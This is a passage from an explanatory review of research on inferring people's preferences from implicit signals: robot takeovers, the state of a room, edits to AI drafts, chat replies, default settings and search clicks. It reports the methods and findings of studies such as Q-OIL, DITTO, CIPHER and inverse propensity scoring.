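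With RIFT, the spacecraft landed. It learned from the interventions not to descend too fast, but its preference for landing over hovering came from the prior. In another test, Pronovost and colleagues used a prior trained only on the intervention signal. This prior succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed the success rate because the prior contained no further information about the task.

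RIFT outperformed RLIF across the settings tested, especially when interventions were uninformative and the prior was good. It also performed better when the supervisor reacted late. But all the supervisors were simulated, and in most of the tests they intervened when a single action was worse than the best one by more than a fixed amount.

### When people actually step in

Real people don't seem to follow that rule. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the actions, the researchers separately trained an expert controller for each task and used its estimates of how valuable each situation and action was.

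The robot's actions were about as close to the best available when people stepped in as when they didn't. But before a takeover, the estimated value of the robot's situation had usually stopped rising or begun to fall. People responded to a lack of progress over time, and a single bad action was a poor predictor of when they would step in. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

An earlier paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), similarly noted that people tend to intervene when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a difficult stage of the task, and to hand back control once the robot is through.

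Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested how well different rules predicted interventions in data they had set aside:

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Share of predictions that were right | Share of interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the rate people intervened | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is too low | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. When the robot's progress was poor by this measure, people usually let it carry on. A system that treated their silence as approval would therefore record approval for many periods when the robot was stuck.

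The study may also overstate how much people rely on progress. The paper says participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making insufficient progress. If the researchers gave participants those criteria, the result partly reflects the instructions. The instructions make it harder to explain why single actions predicted so little, because participants could have counted a single action as "failing".

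These results count against methods that label each action separately as good or bad. If someone takes over because the robot has been stuck for ten seconds, its last action may have been reasonable, and the mistake may have come much earlier, when the person did nothing. Labelling a longer period before the takeover as bad, as Spencer and colleagues did, helps only if that period includes the mistake.

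### Corrections that are not improvements

In the same data, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, where chance would be 50%. A robot that treated each of these corrections as an improvement would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

People were also slower when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task from the start. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the task would still take after each action, compared with the best action in that situation. On average, it would take 1.91 times as many steps after actions in demonstrations and 3.16 times as many after actions in corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from finishing the task at the end of the takeover than at the beginning.

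This may be partly because a person who takes over has to start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached. People may also have had a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was about to succeed from the right. Either grasp would have completed the task. An observer who treated the correction as a preference would infer that the person disliked grasping from the right, when the person had only failed to realize what the robot was doing.

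Corrections can still show roughly where to look for better behaviour. The Q-OIL algorithm gives the robot a bonus for actions people took while in control, which encourages it to explore similar actions, but the algorithm still measures success by whether the task gets done. It also stops the bonus from spreading to the moments before a takeover, because otherwise the robot would learn to value the mistakes that made people step in.

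On a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than competing methods'. In one two-armed task, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in half of its attempts, while the strongest competitor never did. These results support treating corrections as hints, at least where the robot has some other measure of success, which a robot trying to learn someone's preferences often lacks.

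### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A robot can also learn from what people did before it arrived. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is fragile but still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it and presumably wants it unbroken.

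Here the observer compares the room with how it would probably look if Alice didn't care about the vase. Suppose she has crossed the room five times, and someone indifferent to the vase would have a one in two chance of knocking it over on each crossing. If Alice were indifferent, the vase would have a one in 32 chance of surviving. If a careful Alice would always avoid it, finding it intact multiplies the odds that she cares about it by 32.

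Most of what people do leaves no trace. In the same room, a carpet looks the same whether Alice walked on it or around it, so a robot can infer almost nothing from it about whether she minds people walking on it. If walking on the carpet left footprints, its condition would be evidence too.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to every feature of the room at once. It assumes that Alice started in some earlier state and took T steps, choosing each one by the exponential rule. The probability of the room as the robot finds it, given a set of reward weights θ (theta), is then:

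p(current state | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have ended in the current state. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights θ and works out how likely each history is under that guess. For each history, it calculates which change to θ would make Alice's choices more probable. It then averages these changes, counting the likelier histories more, and updates θ. It repeats this until θ settles. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified, so the robot pursues her instruction while respecting the preferences it has inferred.

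Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds against two simpler methods. One penalized any change from the room's original state. The other penalized actions, such as breaking something irreplaceable, that made some states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

| Test | Penalize any change | Penalize making states harder to reach | Infer preferences from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
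| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples without being asked | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, without being asked | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
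| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the second test, the robot that penalized any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In the apple test, the robot found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started. It inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, so it picked more.

In the battery tests, the robot succeeded even though the reward it inferred was partly wrong. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was running. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around, because either preference would explain this state.

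### When nobody had a reason to go there

In the last test, the vase was well away from Alice's shortest route to her goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her preferences. The algorithm correctly gave the vase a weight of almost zero, but the vase was on the robot's own route, and the robot broke it.

The simpler methods avoided the vase because they did not take into account what Alice had done and treated the existing state of the room as worth preserving. This is a reasonable fallback when there is no evidence about someone's preferences, but it also stops the robot from making changes that the person would welcome.

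The failure disappeared when Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting state from the algorithm and had it treat every starting state as equally likely. In some of the histories it then considered, she started at the purple door, and the shortest route from there to her goal went through the vase. The intact vase was now evidence that she had avoided it, so the robot avoided it too.

This was the right result, but it relied on journeys that Alice had not made. If the object had been an empty cardboard box that she would happily have stepped on, the robot would have protected it by the same reasoning. A vague assumption about the past makes the robot more cautious around things people never had to avoid, but the robot still can't distinguish the ones people value from the rest.

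The assumed length of that past, T, also matters. When it was too short, the algorithm learned little, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. When it was too long, the algorithm still learned what to avoid but got worse at inferring what Alice wanted done. Collecting only two apples in 100 steps, for example, would suggest that she did not want apples very much.

A robot that assumes too long a past can also become overconfident. If Alice crossed the room only once, the intact vase only doubles the odds that she cares about it. A robot that assumes she crossed ten times will multiply the odds by 1,024. That did no harm in these tests, because Alice did care about the vase, but a robot could become just as certain that she cares about an object that survived by luck.

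Shah and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept. The robot needed an exact model of how its world worked to distinguish what Alice had caused from what would have happened anyway. The researchers also chose by hand which features it considered. They pointed out that some things people value don't result from anyone's efforts. People want air with oxygen in it, but the algorithm would not infer this from the atmosphere, since nobody put the oxygen there.

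The method can make the opposite mistake with things people have neglected. Suppose an unopened parcel has sat in Alice's hallway for a year. She could have moved it on any day, and the algorithm's model of her doesn't account for inattention or the effort of moving it. So the longer the parcel stays there, the more confident the robot becomes that Alice likes it where it is.

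## What edits to an AI's draft reveal about the writer

A finished draft from a writing assistant is a default, because it goes out unchanged if the writer just presses send. An edit is a departure from that default, and it gives more detail than the turn of a dial because it shows which words the writer rejected and what replaced them. Two methods from 2024 treat a model's output as the default, and a newer one learns from what people type next. Their developers tested them mainly on real or simulated people who had good reason to object when a text didn't suit them. A large experiment has since measured how often writers change a draft that misrepresents them.

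### Ranking a person's writing above the model's

Language models learn from the judgements of many people, so their writing tends to sound like nobody in particular. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, set out to adapt a model to one person using fewer than ten samples of that person's writing. Their method, DITTO, gets more out of these few demonstrations by assuming that they are better, by the person's own standards, than anything the model would write for the same task. It works in three steps:

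1. Train the model briefly to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Have the model write several texts for each task, and record the person's demonstration as preferred to every one of them.
3. Update the model on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which raises the implicit reward of the preferred text, then go back to step 2 with the updated model.

With seven demonstrations and ten model outputs for each, one round produces 70 comparisons. Later rounds also reuse old outputs. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons compare a demonstration with the current model's output, and 20% compare one with an earlier version's output. The other 10% rank a later version's output above an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model keeps improving.

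DITTO's reference model stays fixed after step 1. When Shaikh and colleagues let it change along with the model, DITTO's win rate on one set of authors fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. They suspect overfitting caused the drop.

In the main test of DITTO, a separate model was trained on seven texts by each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to the writer's real work. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons, compared with 65% for models trained only to imitate the same texts and 59% for GPT-4 with the texts in its prompt.

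Sixteen people then tried the method on their own emails. Each wrote four demonstrations and compared emails from five methods on new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons. GPT-4 won 46.9% when participants wrote their own instructions for it, even though many of them were PhD students with prompting experience.

Demonstrations also seemed to carry far more information than choices between two outputs. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and separately judged 500 pairs of model outputs. Training on the four demonstrations gave better results than training on the 500 judgements, though this was tested on only one person.

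The 16 participants saw a GPT-4 draft for each task, which they could edit or ignore when writing their demonstrations. DITTO compared the finished emails with the outputs of a different model, Mistral 7B, so the default that participants saw was not the baseline used in training. Any GPT-4 phrase that a participant left in place therefore counted as the participant's own writing, and training favoured it over whatever Mistral would have written.

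For example, GPT-4 drafted an email for one participant asking a faculty member for advice on preparing a mentorship application. The participant replaced nearly all of it with a specific question about which researchers were taking students that summer, but kept the subject line, which still described the email as a request for guidance on preparing an application. DITTO could not distinguish the question the participant had written from the subject line they had only tolerated.

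### Describing the preference in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, left the model unchanged and tried to describe the user's preference in words. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits, and that an assistant that knew this preference would write drafts that the user edits as little as possible.

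CIPHER, an algorithm that infers a user's preferences from their edits, keeps a list of past requests, each with a short description of the user's apparent preference, such as "bullet points" or "informal". For a new request, it looks up the most similar past ones, has a language model merge their descriptions into one, and writes a draft to match. The user then edits the draft. If the changes exceed a set threshold, the language model compares the two versions and describes the preference that would best explain the edits. CIPHER stores this description for future requests.

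If the changes fall below the threshold, CIPHER instead stores the description it has just used. Gao and colleagues explain that a language model asked to account for a minimal edit would wrongly report that the user has no preference. But storing the old description treats an unedited draft as confirmation, which is the same mistake as assuming that someone who leaves a thermostat alone is happy with the temperature. If CIPHER has inferred "detailed and formal" for a manager who likes short emails but only bothers to cut very long ones, it stores that wrong description again each time the manager sends a moderately long draft unchanged.

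The researchers measured how much a user simulated by GPT-4 had to edit the assistant's drafts, counting the word fragments the user inserted, deleted or replaced across 200 requests.

| | Reduction in editing, summaries | Reduction in editing, emails |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER, best version | 32% | 73% |
| Assistant that knows the true preference | 86% | 94% |

The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document, which CIPHER had to infer. Two simpler methods inferred a single preference for all documents. On summaries, the user had to do 20% and 35% more editing with these methods than with an assistant that learned nothing, so inferring the wrong preference was worse than inferring none. CIPHER made smaller mistakes of the same kind, such as missing the user's preference for short sentences.

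The researchers designed these tests so that an untouched draft meant approval. The simulated user first checked whether the draft matched its preference and edited only if it didn't. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4 always changed something when they just asked it to edit. They similarly told three human testers to leave a draft alone if it matched an assigned style.

CIPHER's descriptions do have the advantage that users can read and correct them. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in an assistant for organising seminars. The assistant turns a user's edits into written policies and email templates for later use.

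### Learning from the next message

People who use a chatbot often don't edit its answer at all, and instead tell it what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these replies as training data. Their method shows the model the user's reply as a hint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for word i is:

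A_i = log(probability with the hint / probability without it)

The baseline is the model's behaviour before the user's reply. Suppose the model opened a work email with "Hey", which had a probability of 0.3, and the user asked for a more formal version. Given that request, the probability of "Hey" might fall to 0.03. The log-ratio is then negative (−2.30), so training makes "Hey" less likely the next time someone wants help with a work email.

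Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under idealised assumptions this signal measures the user's hidden reward, apart from a normalising term. The assumptions include that people choose their replies by a version of the exponential rule and that the model interprets the reply as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would.

The training data came from about 20,000 real conversations with older OpenAI models, selected by other researchers for signs of feedback. It excluded about 6,000 in which the user never replied. Training on the rest raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model improved more on the same test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. Training on unselected conversations also helped the larger model, but less.

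The method also adapted quickly to individual users simulated by another language model. For a user who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges.

Unlike CIPHER, this method does not count silence as approval. A conversation that ends after one answer contributes nothing, and when a user moves on to an unrelated question, the signal is usually close to zero, though occasionally slightly positive. But the method learns only from people who write back, and only about faults they noticed and thought worth mentioning.

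### Writers who leave the draft alone

When a writer leaves an AI's draft unedited, we normally can't tell whether it says what they would have said, because they never wrote their own version. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people write their own version first. They gave 1,501 British adults three political statements each, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each statement, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

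One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph, based on the participant's rating, reasons or full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit this draft until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the drafts, and most of the changes were small. The median similarity between a draft and its edited version was 0.96, where 1 means identical.

About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that an AI had written some of them. They rated the AI versions as more extreme than the same writers' own paragraphs (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8), more optimistic (9.6) and more informative (23.4), but less angry (3.7). The AI versions included the writers' edits, and the figures leave out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph.

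An assistant that counted untouched drafts as confirmed would therefore get most of these writers slightly wrong, and in the same direction. Giving the AI more of the writer's own words reduced the problem but did not remove it:

| What the AI received | Average change in readers' ratings (20 scales, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.5 |
| The writer's list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The writer's paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 |
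| The writer's paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 |

The errors were also larger for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident. Writers at the 10th percentile of confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. Part of that gap is probably regression to the mean, since an unusually low-rated paragraph will often be followed by one rated closer to average. Even so, the AI paragraphs were more alike than the human ones on most of the qualities readers rated. An observer who learned about these people from the drafts they approved would find it harder to tell the hesitant ones from the confident ones.

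### Whether the AI's version was the better one

The writers' own paragraphs are an imperfect record of what they think. Someone who writes 100 words for an online study may express themselves badly, and the AI may put their view better. The writers' choices offer some support for this. When Röttger and colleagues asked which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion, writers strictly preferred the AI's in 63% of cases. In 52% of those cases, or about a third of all cases, they said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own did. They had already written their own version, so saving effort can't explain the preference.

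However, when the researchers compared readers' impressions with writers' reports about themselves, such as how confident they were, the impressions were less accurate for the AI paragraphs. Both findings could be right if a draft includes the reasons a writer would want to give but states them too strongly. Writers may check that they agree with each sentence without considering how confident the whole paragraph sounds.

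A writer may also prefer a text for its effect on readers. In a later study by the same team, AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further towards the writer's side than human paragraphs did. Someone who wants to win an argument has reason to send the more persuasive version, even if it overstates their view. Their choice is therefore weaker evidence of what they believe than of which text they want to send.

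Most writers did not want AI to make their political opinions seem more extreme. They rated their comfort with this at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for AI making their writing clearer. The researchers therefore tested warnings in a study of another 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a notice before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. One version said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the draft or preferred it.

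Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain why writers accept these drafts. That seems right about the risk in general, but a writer who knows that AI drafts tend to exaggerate still has to work out whether a particular draft does.

### Changing the draft changes the final text

The team then tried to fix the drafts, this time with 769 writers and an AI that drafted from their lists of reasons. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. A method called reranking worked better. The researchers trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find a draft, and another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, how extreme they would find the writer's own paragraph. The AI produced several drafts, and the system picked the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph,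 penalizing drafts that were too extreme more than those that were too mild.

Reranking reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%. Writers had liked how confident and clear the ordinary AI drafts made them seem, and the reranked drafts made them seem less so. Readers' impressions of extremity and confidence were closely linked, so it was hard to reduce one without the other.

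This experiment also directly measures a default effect. Each writer received an ordinary draft for one statement and a reranked draft for another, in random order. Although writers had the same chance to edit both, the final texts differed by four points in how extreme they seemed. If writers had edited until the text matched their opinion, as the researchers had asked, the starting draft would not have mattered.

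### Why DITTO's participants edited so much

Participants in DITTO's user study edited their drafts much more than those in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The normalised edit distance between GPT-4's draft and the participant's final email averaged 0.43, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete rewrite. The similarity of 0.96 in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues corresponds to a distance of about 0.04, even though it excludes drafts that writers left unchanged.

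The most obvious difference is what the drafts lacked. GPT-4 had a one-line task and no information about the person. Asked for an email to a friend about a recent film, it wrote about *Inception* and left a blank for the friend's name. The participant had just seen *Tenet*, so they couldn't use the draft and wrote a new one in their own very informal style. An opinion paragraph about vaccination needs no such facts. When the AI had only a writer's rating from 0 to 100, it could still produce something the writer could send, and even then writers edited fewer than 30% of the drafts.

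If this explanation is right, people edit when a draft contains something they can't send, and fix the tone at the same time. A system could then learn much more about someone's style from drafts that get the facts wrong than from drafts that are nearly right.

But the studies differed in other ways. DITTO's participants knew they were supplying examples of how they wanted emails written, whereas the British writers had already expressed themselves in their own paragraph. DITTO's 16 participants came from Twitter, while the 1,501 in the British study matched the British population by age, gender and race. The British study also used newer models. DITTO's figure includes anyone who ignored the draft and started from scratch, so it measures more than editing. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

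### Suggestions that arrive during writing

A draft can influence a writer before there is anything to edit. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that suggested the next few words whenever someone paused. They set it up to argue for or against social media. After writing a short opinion piece on the subject, 19 people watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

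One of them said that "suggestions are more like a default". Several said they accepted a suggestion as long as they agreed with it or it didn't contradict what they planned to say. Another found it harder to come up with a sentence than to read one and decide whether they agreed. Some also took the polished wording as a sign of expertise. These accounts include several of the usual reasons for keeping a default, such as saving effort and treating the default as advice.

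The writers nevertheless felt in control, because they could always delete a suggestion later. One had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Someone who read only the final text would think these were the points the writer most wanted to make.

Looking only at the words people typed themselves does not solve this problem. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions in an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. The topics of the suggestions strongly predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link may reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, since it continued whatever they had begun. But if suggestions also give people ideas, as the interviews indicate,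 then a sentence that appears to depart from the AI's text may still be about a topic the AI suggested.

### Asking writers to give a reason

Requiring writers to explain their decisions may make them more selective, although warnings did not. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal and then received eight suggestions from an AI. Four were sound, and the researchers had designed the other four to be flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. Of the 129 students compared, some only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

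If a student wants sound rather than flawed advice, the results show how well a click indicates that preference. The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates, since there were equal numbers of sound and flawed suggestions.

| What students had to do | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Share of accepted suggestions that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 81% | 65% | 55% |
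| Accept or reject, and explain why | 86% | 41% | 68% |

When students gave no reason for accepting a suggestion, their acceptance was only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting whether the suggestion was sound. Rejections were more informative, and they also became more reliable when students gave a reason. About 65% of the suggestions rejected without a reason were flawed, compared with 81% of those rejected with one.

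The explanations were often superficial, and students who wrote them still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Tao and colleagues can't say whether the reasoning helped students or whether they benefited just from slowing down to write something. The same requirement might also do less for the opinion paragraphs, because a careful student could find the errors in the flawed suggestions, but an overconfident tone can't be traced to a single wrong sentence.

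In many commercial writing tools, accepting suggestions reveals even less about the writer's preferences. Tao and colleagues describe how these tools list a series of revisions and then ask whether to apply them all, so accepting everything takes one click, while choosing individual revisions takes many. The experiment gave a third group this kind of choice, but a configuration error stopped students who wanted only some of the suggestions from selecting more than one. The experiment therefore could not show how much the accept-all button changes what people accept.

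## When the system that learns also sets the default

An assistant that treats an unedited draft as approval will write the next draft in the same style. If the writer sends that one unchanged too, the assistant becomes more confident that the writer likes the style, even though it has never shown the writer another. The same loop can form whenever a system infers which option people prefer, makes it the default, and then counts the people who keep it as confirmation. In the pension studies, an employer set the default and economists examined the results, but when the learning system sets the default itself, a mistaken estimate helps produce the data that seems to support it.

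### How the loop works

Suppose an app has two settings, A and B. Sixty percent of its users are passive and keep whichever setting is the default. The other 40% are active and pick the setting they prefer. In both groups, half the users prefer A and half prefer B.

| Default | Passive users who end with A | Active users who end with A | All users who end with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 80% |
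| B | 0% | 20% | 20% |

If the company starts with A as the default, 80% of users end with A, so it concludes that most people prefer A and keeps it as the default. If it had started with B, 80% would have ended with B, and it would have concluded that most people prefer B. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a million users divide in the same proportions as a thousand.

A company that keeps whichever setting most users end up with will never change this default. Even if every active user wanted B, the passive 60% would still give A a majority. The loop is weaker when fewer users are passive, but it doesn't disappear. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of search engine users were persistently inattentive. With that share, a default keeps its majority as long as at least about a quarter of the active users like it.

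A system that personalises its defaults runs the loop separately for each user. Suppose its model treats each user as passive on a random 10% of days, when in fact the same 60% of users are passive every day. If a user leaves A in place for three days, the system calculates a 99.9% probability that the user prefers A, but the true probability is only 62.5%.

The company can break the loop by giving each new user A or B at random. In each group, 20% of users then switch to the other option. The formula for consistent choosers, applied to these two switching rates, correctly gives 50% as the share of active users who prefer A.

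The company can also avoid locking itself in by changing how it uses the results. Suppose it gives everyone A at first, and 80% end with A. It then gives A to a random 80% of new users and the other setting to the rest, and updates the split the same way after each round. The share who start with A goes from 100% to 80%, 68% and 61%, and keeps falling towards 50%, with each round closing 40% of the remaining gap. This works because some users keep starting with the less popular setting, so the company keeps collecting evidence that could show its estimate is wrong.

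### The top search result

Search engines face a similar problem with the order of their results. The top result isn't strictly a default, since no page opens until the user clicks, but it takes the least effort to find and choose. If a search engine ranks pages by how many clicks they get, the top page will get clicks partly because it is at the top.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) measured this by tracking the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. This could have been because the first result was usually better, so the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly swapped the top two results for some of them. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked.

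On normal and swapped pages combined, when the judges thought the first result was better, students clicked only the first result 34 times and only the second twice. When the judges thought the second was better, students still clicked only the first result 15 times and only the second 9 times. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias". The students seem to have taken Google's ranking as advice, as some people do with a default.

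Relevance still affected what people clicked. A third group saw the whole page of results in reverse order, and the average rank of the results they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66 on normal pages.

The study also tested ways to infer preferences from clicks. If a student skips the second result and clicks the third, the third is probably more relevant to that student than the second. These inferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time in the first group of students, close to the 89.5% of the time that judges agreed with each other. They were about as accurate on swapped and reversed pages.

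Another rule treats a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it. This rule agreed with the judges 84% of the time in the first group, but that figure is misleading because the rule mostly repeats Google's own ranking. It would have agreed 62.4% of the time even if students had always clicked the first result without reading anything. On reversed pages, it agreed only 70% of the time. Clicks that follow the ranking are therefore weaker evidence than clicks that go against it, just as keeping a default is weaker evidence than leaving it.

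Learning only from clicks that go against the ranking causes a different error. Skipped results are always above the clicked one, so every inferred preference is for a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that systems trained this way tend to reverse the original order.

### Weighting clicks by position

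Their alternative uses every click but gives more weight to clicks on results that people were unlikely to see. It assumes that someone clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and that the chance of looking depends only on its position:

P(click on result y at rank k) = p_k · r(y)

Here r(y) is 1 if the user finds the result relevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability of looking at rank k, known as the propensity. If each click counts as 1/p_k, the average contribution of a result is:

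p_k · r(y) · (1 / p_k) = r(y)

Weighting the clicks cancels the effect of position. Suppose everyone looks at rank 1 and 10% of users look at rank 10. In 1,000 searches, 300 users would find the page at rank 1 relevant and 600 would find the page at rank 10 relevant. The page at rank 1 gets 300 clicks and the page at rank 10 gets 60, so the less relevant page leads by five to one in the raw counts. Dividing each count by the share of users who look at that rank gives 300 and 600.

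The same step allows a company to judge a new ranking without showing it to anyone. One measure of a ranking is the sum of the positions of the relevant results, where a lower total is better. The company can estimate it from old clicks:

estimated total = Σ (position in the new ranking) / p_k

The sum covers only the results people clicked, so the company doesn't have to decide whether users rejected the others or never saw them. For each clicked result, k is the rank at which it appeared when it was clicked. The sum's average over many searches is the true total. But p_k must be above zero for every relevant result, because no weight can make up for a result that nobody had a chance to see.

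*To Model or to Intervene* (2019), which compares this approach with changing the rankings during learning, calls the weighting "inverse propensity scoring". To use it, the company has to know the propensities. Joachims and colleagues estimated them by randomly swapping the top result with one further down. If R is the share of users who would click on the usual top result when they look at it, then:

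click rate at rank k / click rate at rank 1 = (p_k · R) / (p_1 · R) = p_k / p_1

R cancels because the swap is random, which makes the results equally good on average in both positions. The company needs only the ratios, since multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking looks best.

They tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. From seven days of swaps, they estimated that the lowest propensity was about 0.12 times the propensity at the top position, so a click at the lowest-propensity position counted about eight times as much as a click at the top. They then trained a new ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks and compared it with the existing hand-made ranking by mixing results from both on the same page. Users clicked more on the new ranking's results in 87 searches and on the old one's in 48, with 83 ties. The weighted method also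 beat the same method without weights, by 95 to 60 with 102 ties.

In simulations, the unweighted method hardly improved with more clicks, while the weighted one approached the performance of a system trained on complete relevance ratings. But with little data, the unweighted method did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks could distort the weighted method's results. Underestimating small propensities could do a lot of harm, while overestimating them did little, so designers can limit the damage by capping the weights.

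The model leaves out the trust that the 2005 experiment found. If trust raises the click rate at the top by the same proportion for good and bad results, the swaps measure it along with attention, and the weights correct for both. If trust mainly raises the click rate of bad results, a single weight per position can't correct for it in both good and bad results.

### Finding random variation that already exists

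Swaps make search results worse for the people who see them. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* that companies often don't need to make swaps. Search services often run several ranking systems at once, for instance in A/B tests that randomly assign users to an old or a new version. If one version puts a page third and the other puts it fifth, the random assignment works like a random swap between those two positions.

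On a search engine for scientific papers, three ranking systems placed 93% of documents at different ranks. Applied to about half of 53,000 searches, this method gave nearly the same propensities as deliberate swaps did in the other half, with less uncertainty. It also worked for Google Drive, where the two versions being tested gave identical top-five lists for 75% of searches. Propensities estimated from raw click rates were much further from those measured by deliberate swaps.

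A heating company that is already testing two starting temperatures could use its records in the same way, as long as it doesn't start some homes at 21 degrees because it believes those residents like warmth.

*Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) explains that methods designed for old records can't directly benefit from changes the system makes while it is learning, and that methods designed to make such changes do badly without them. It proposes an estimator that works in both settings. A system that keeps revising its own defaults would need something similar, because each person's record then covers several defaults.

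### Who pays for random defaults

The main objection to randomising is that some people get a worse option so that the company can learn. This is more serious the more preferences lean one way. In the example with settings A and B, 30% of users end up with the setting they don't want whether the company gives everyone A, gives everyone B or tosses a coin for each user, so randomising only changes which users they are.

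Now suppose 90% of users prefer A, and 60% are still passive. With A as the default, 6% of users end up with the wrong setting, and with B, 54% do. Choosing each user's default by coin toss would leave 30% with the wrong setting. The company can learn nearly as much, and leave far fewer people with the wrong setting, by making B the default for only 50 out of 1,000 users. About 24 more people get the wrong setting than if everyone had started with A, but the company can estimate the share of active users who prefer A with a standard error of about two percentage points.

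The objection is therefore strongest when the company already has good evidence for one option, which is also when it has the least to learn. A company that is unsure which option is better has no known better default to withhold.

Counting the people affected can still hide an unfair burden. Active users can undo a bad default, so passive users bear nearly all of the harm, and in the pension plan with a 12% default, the employees who stayed at the default earned less than expected. Several years at the wrong savings rate also does far more harm than one evening in a cool living room. It seems reasonable to randomise only for a short time, between options that could plausibly suit the person, and where mistakes are easy to reverse. The Google Drive researchers deliberately swapped only neighbouring results, which are usually of similar quality. A company can also tell people that their default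 is assigned at random, as Roshan did with its Afghan employees, which also keeps them from mistaking the default for advice.

Even a harmless experiment with random defaults leaves open what the passive 60% want. The alternatives differ in how much they reveal about these users:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the default | Some passive users get a worse option | What passive users want |
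| Require a choice | Everyone's time | Whether people understood the choice |
| Change how hard it is to leave | New controls, and wasted effort if leaving gets harder | What the remaining passive users want |
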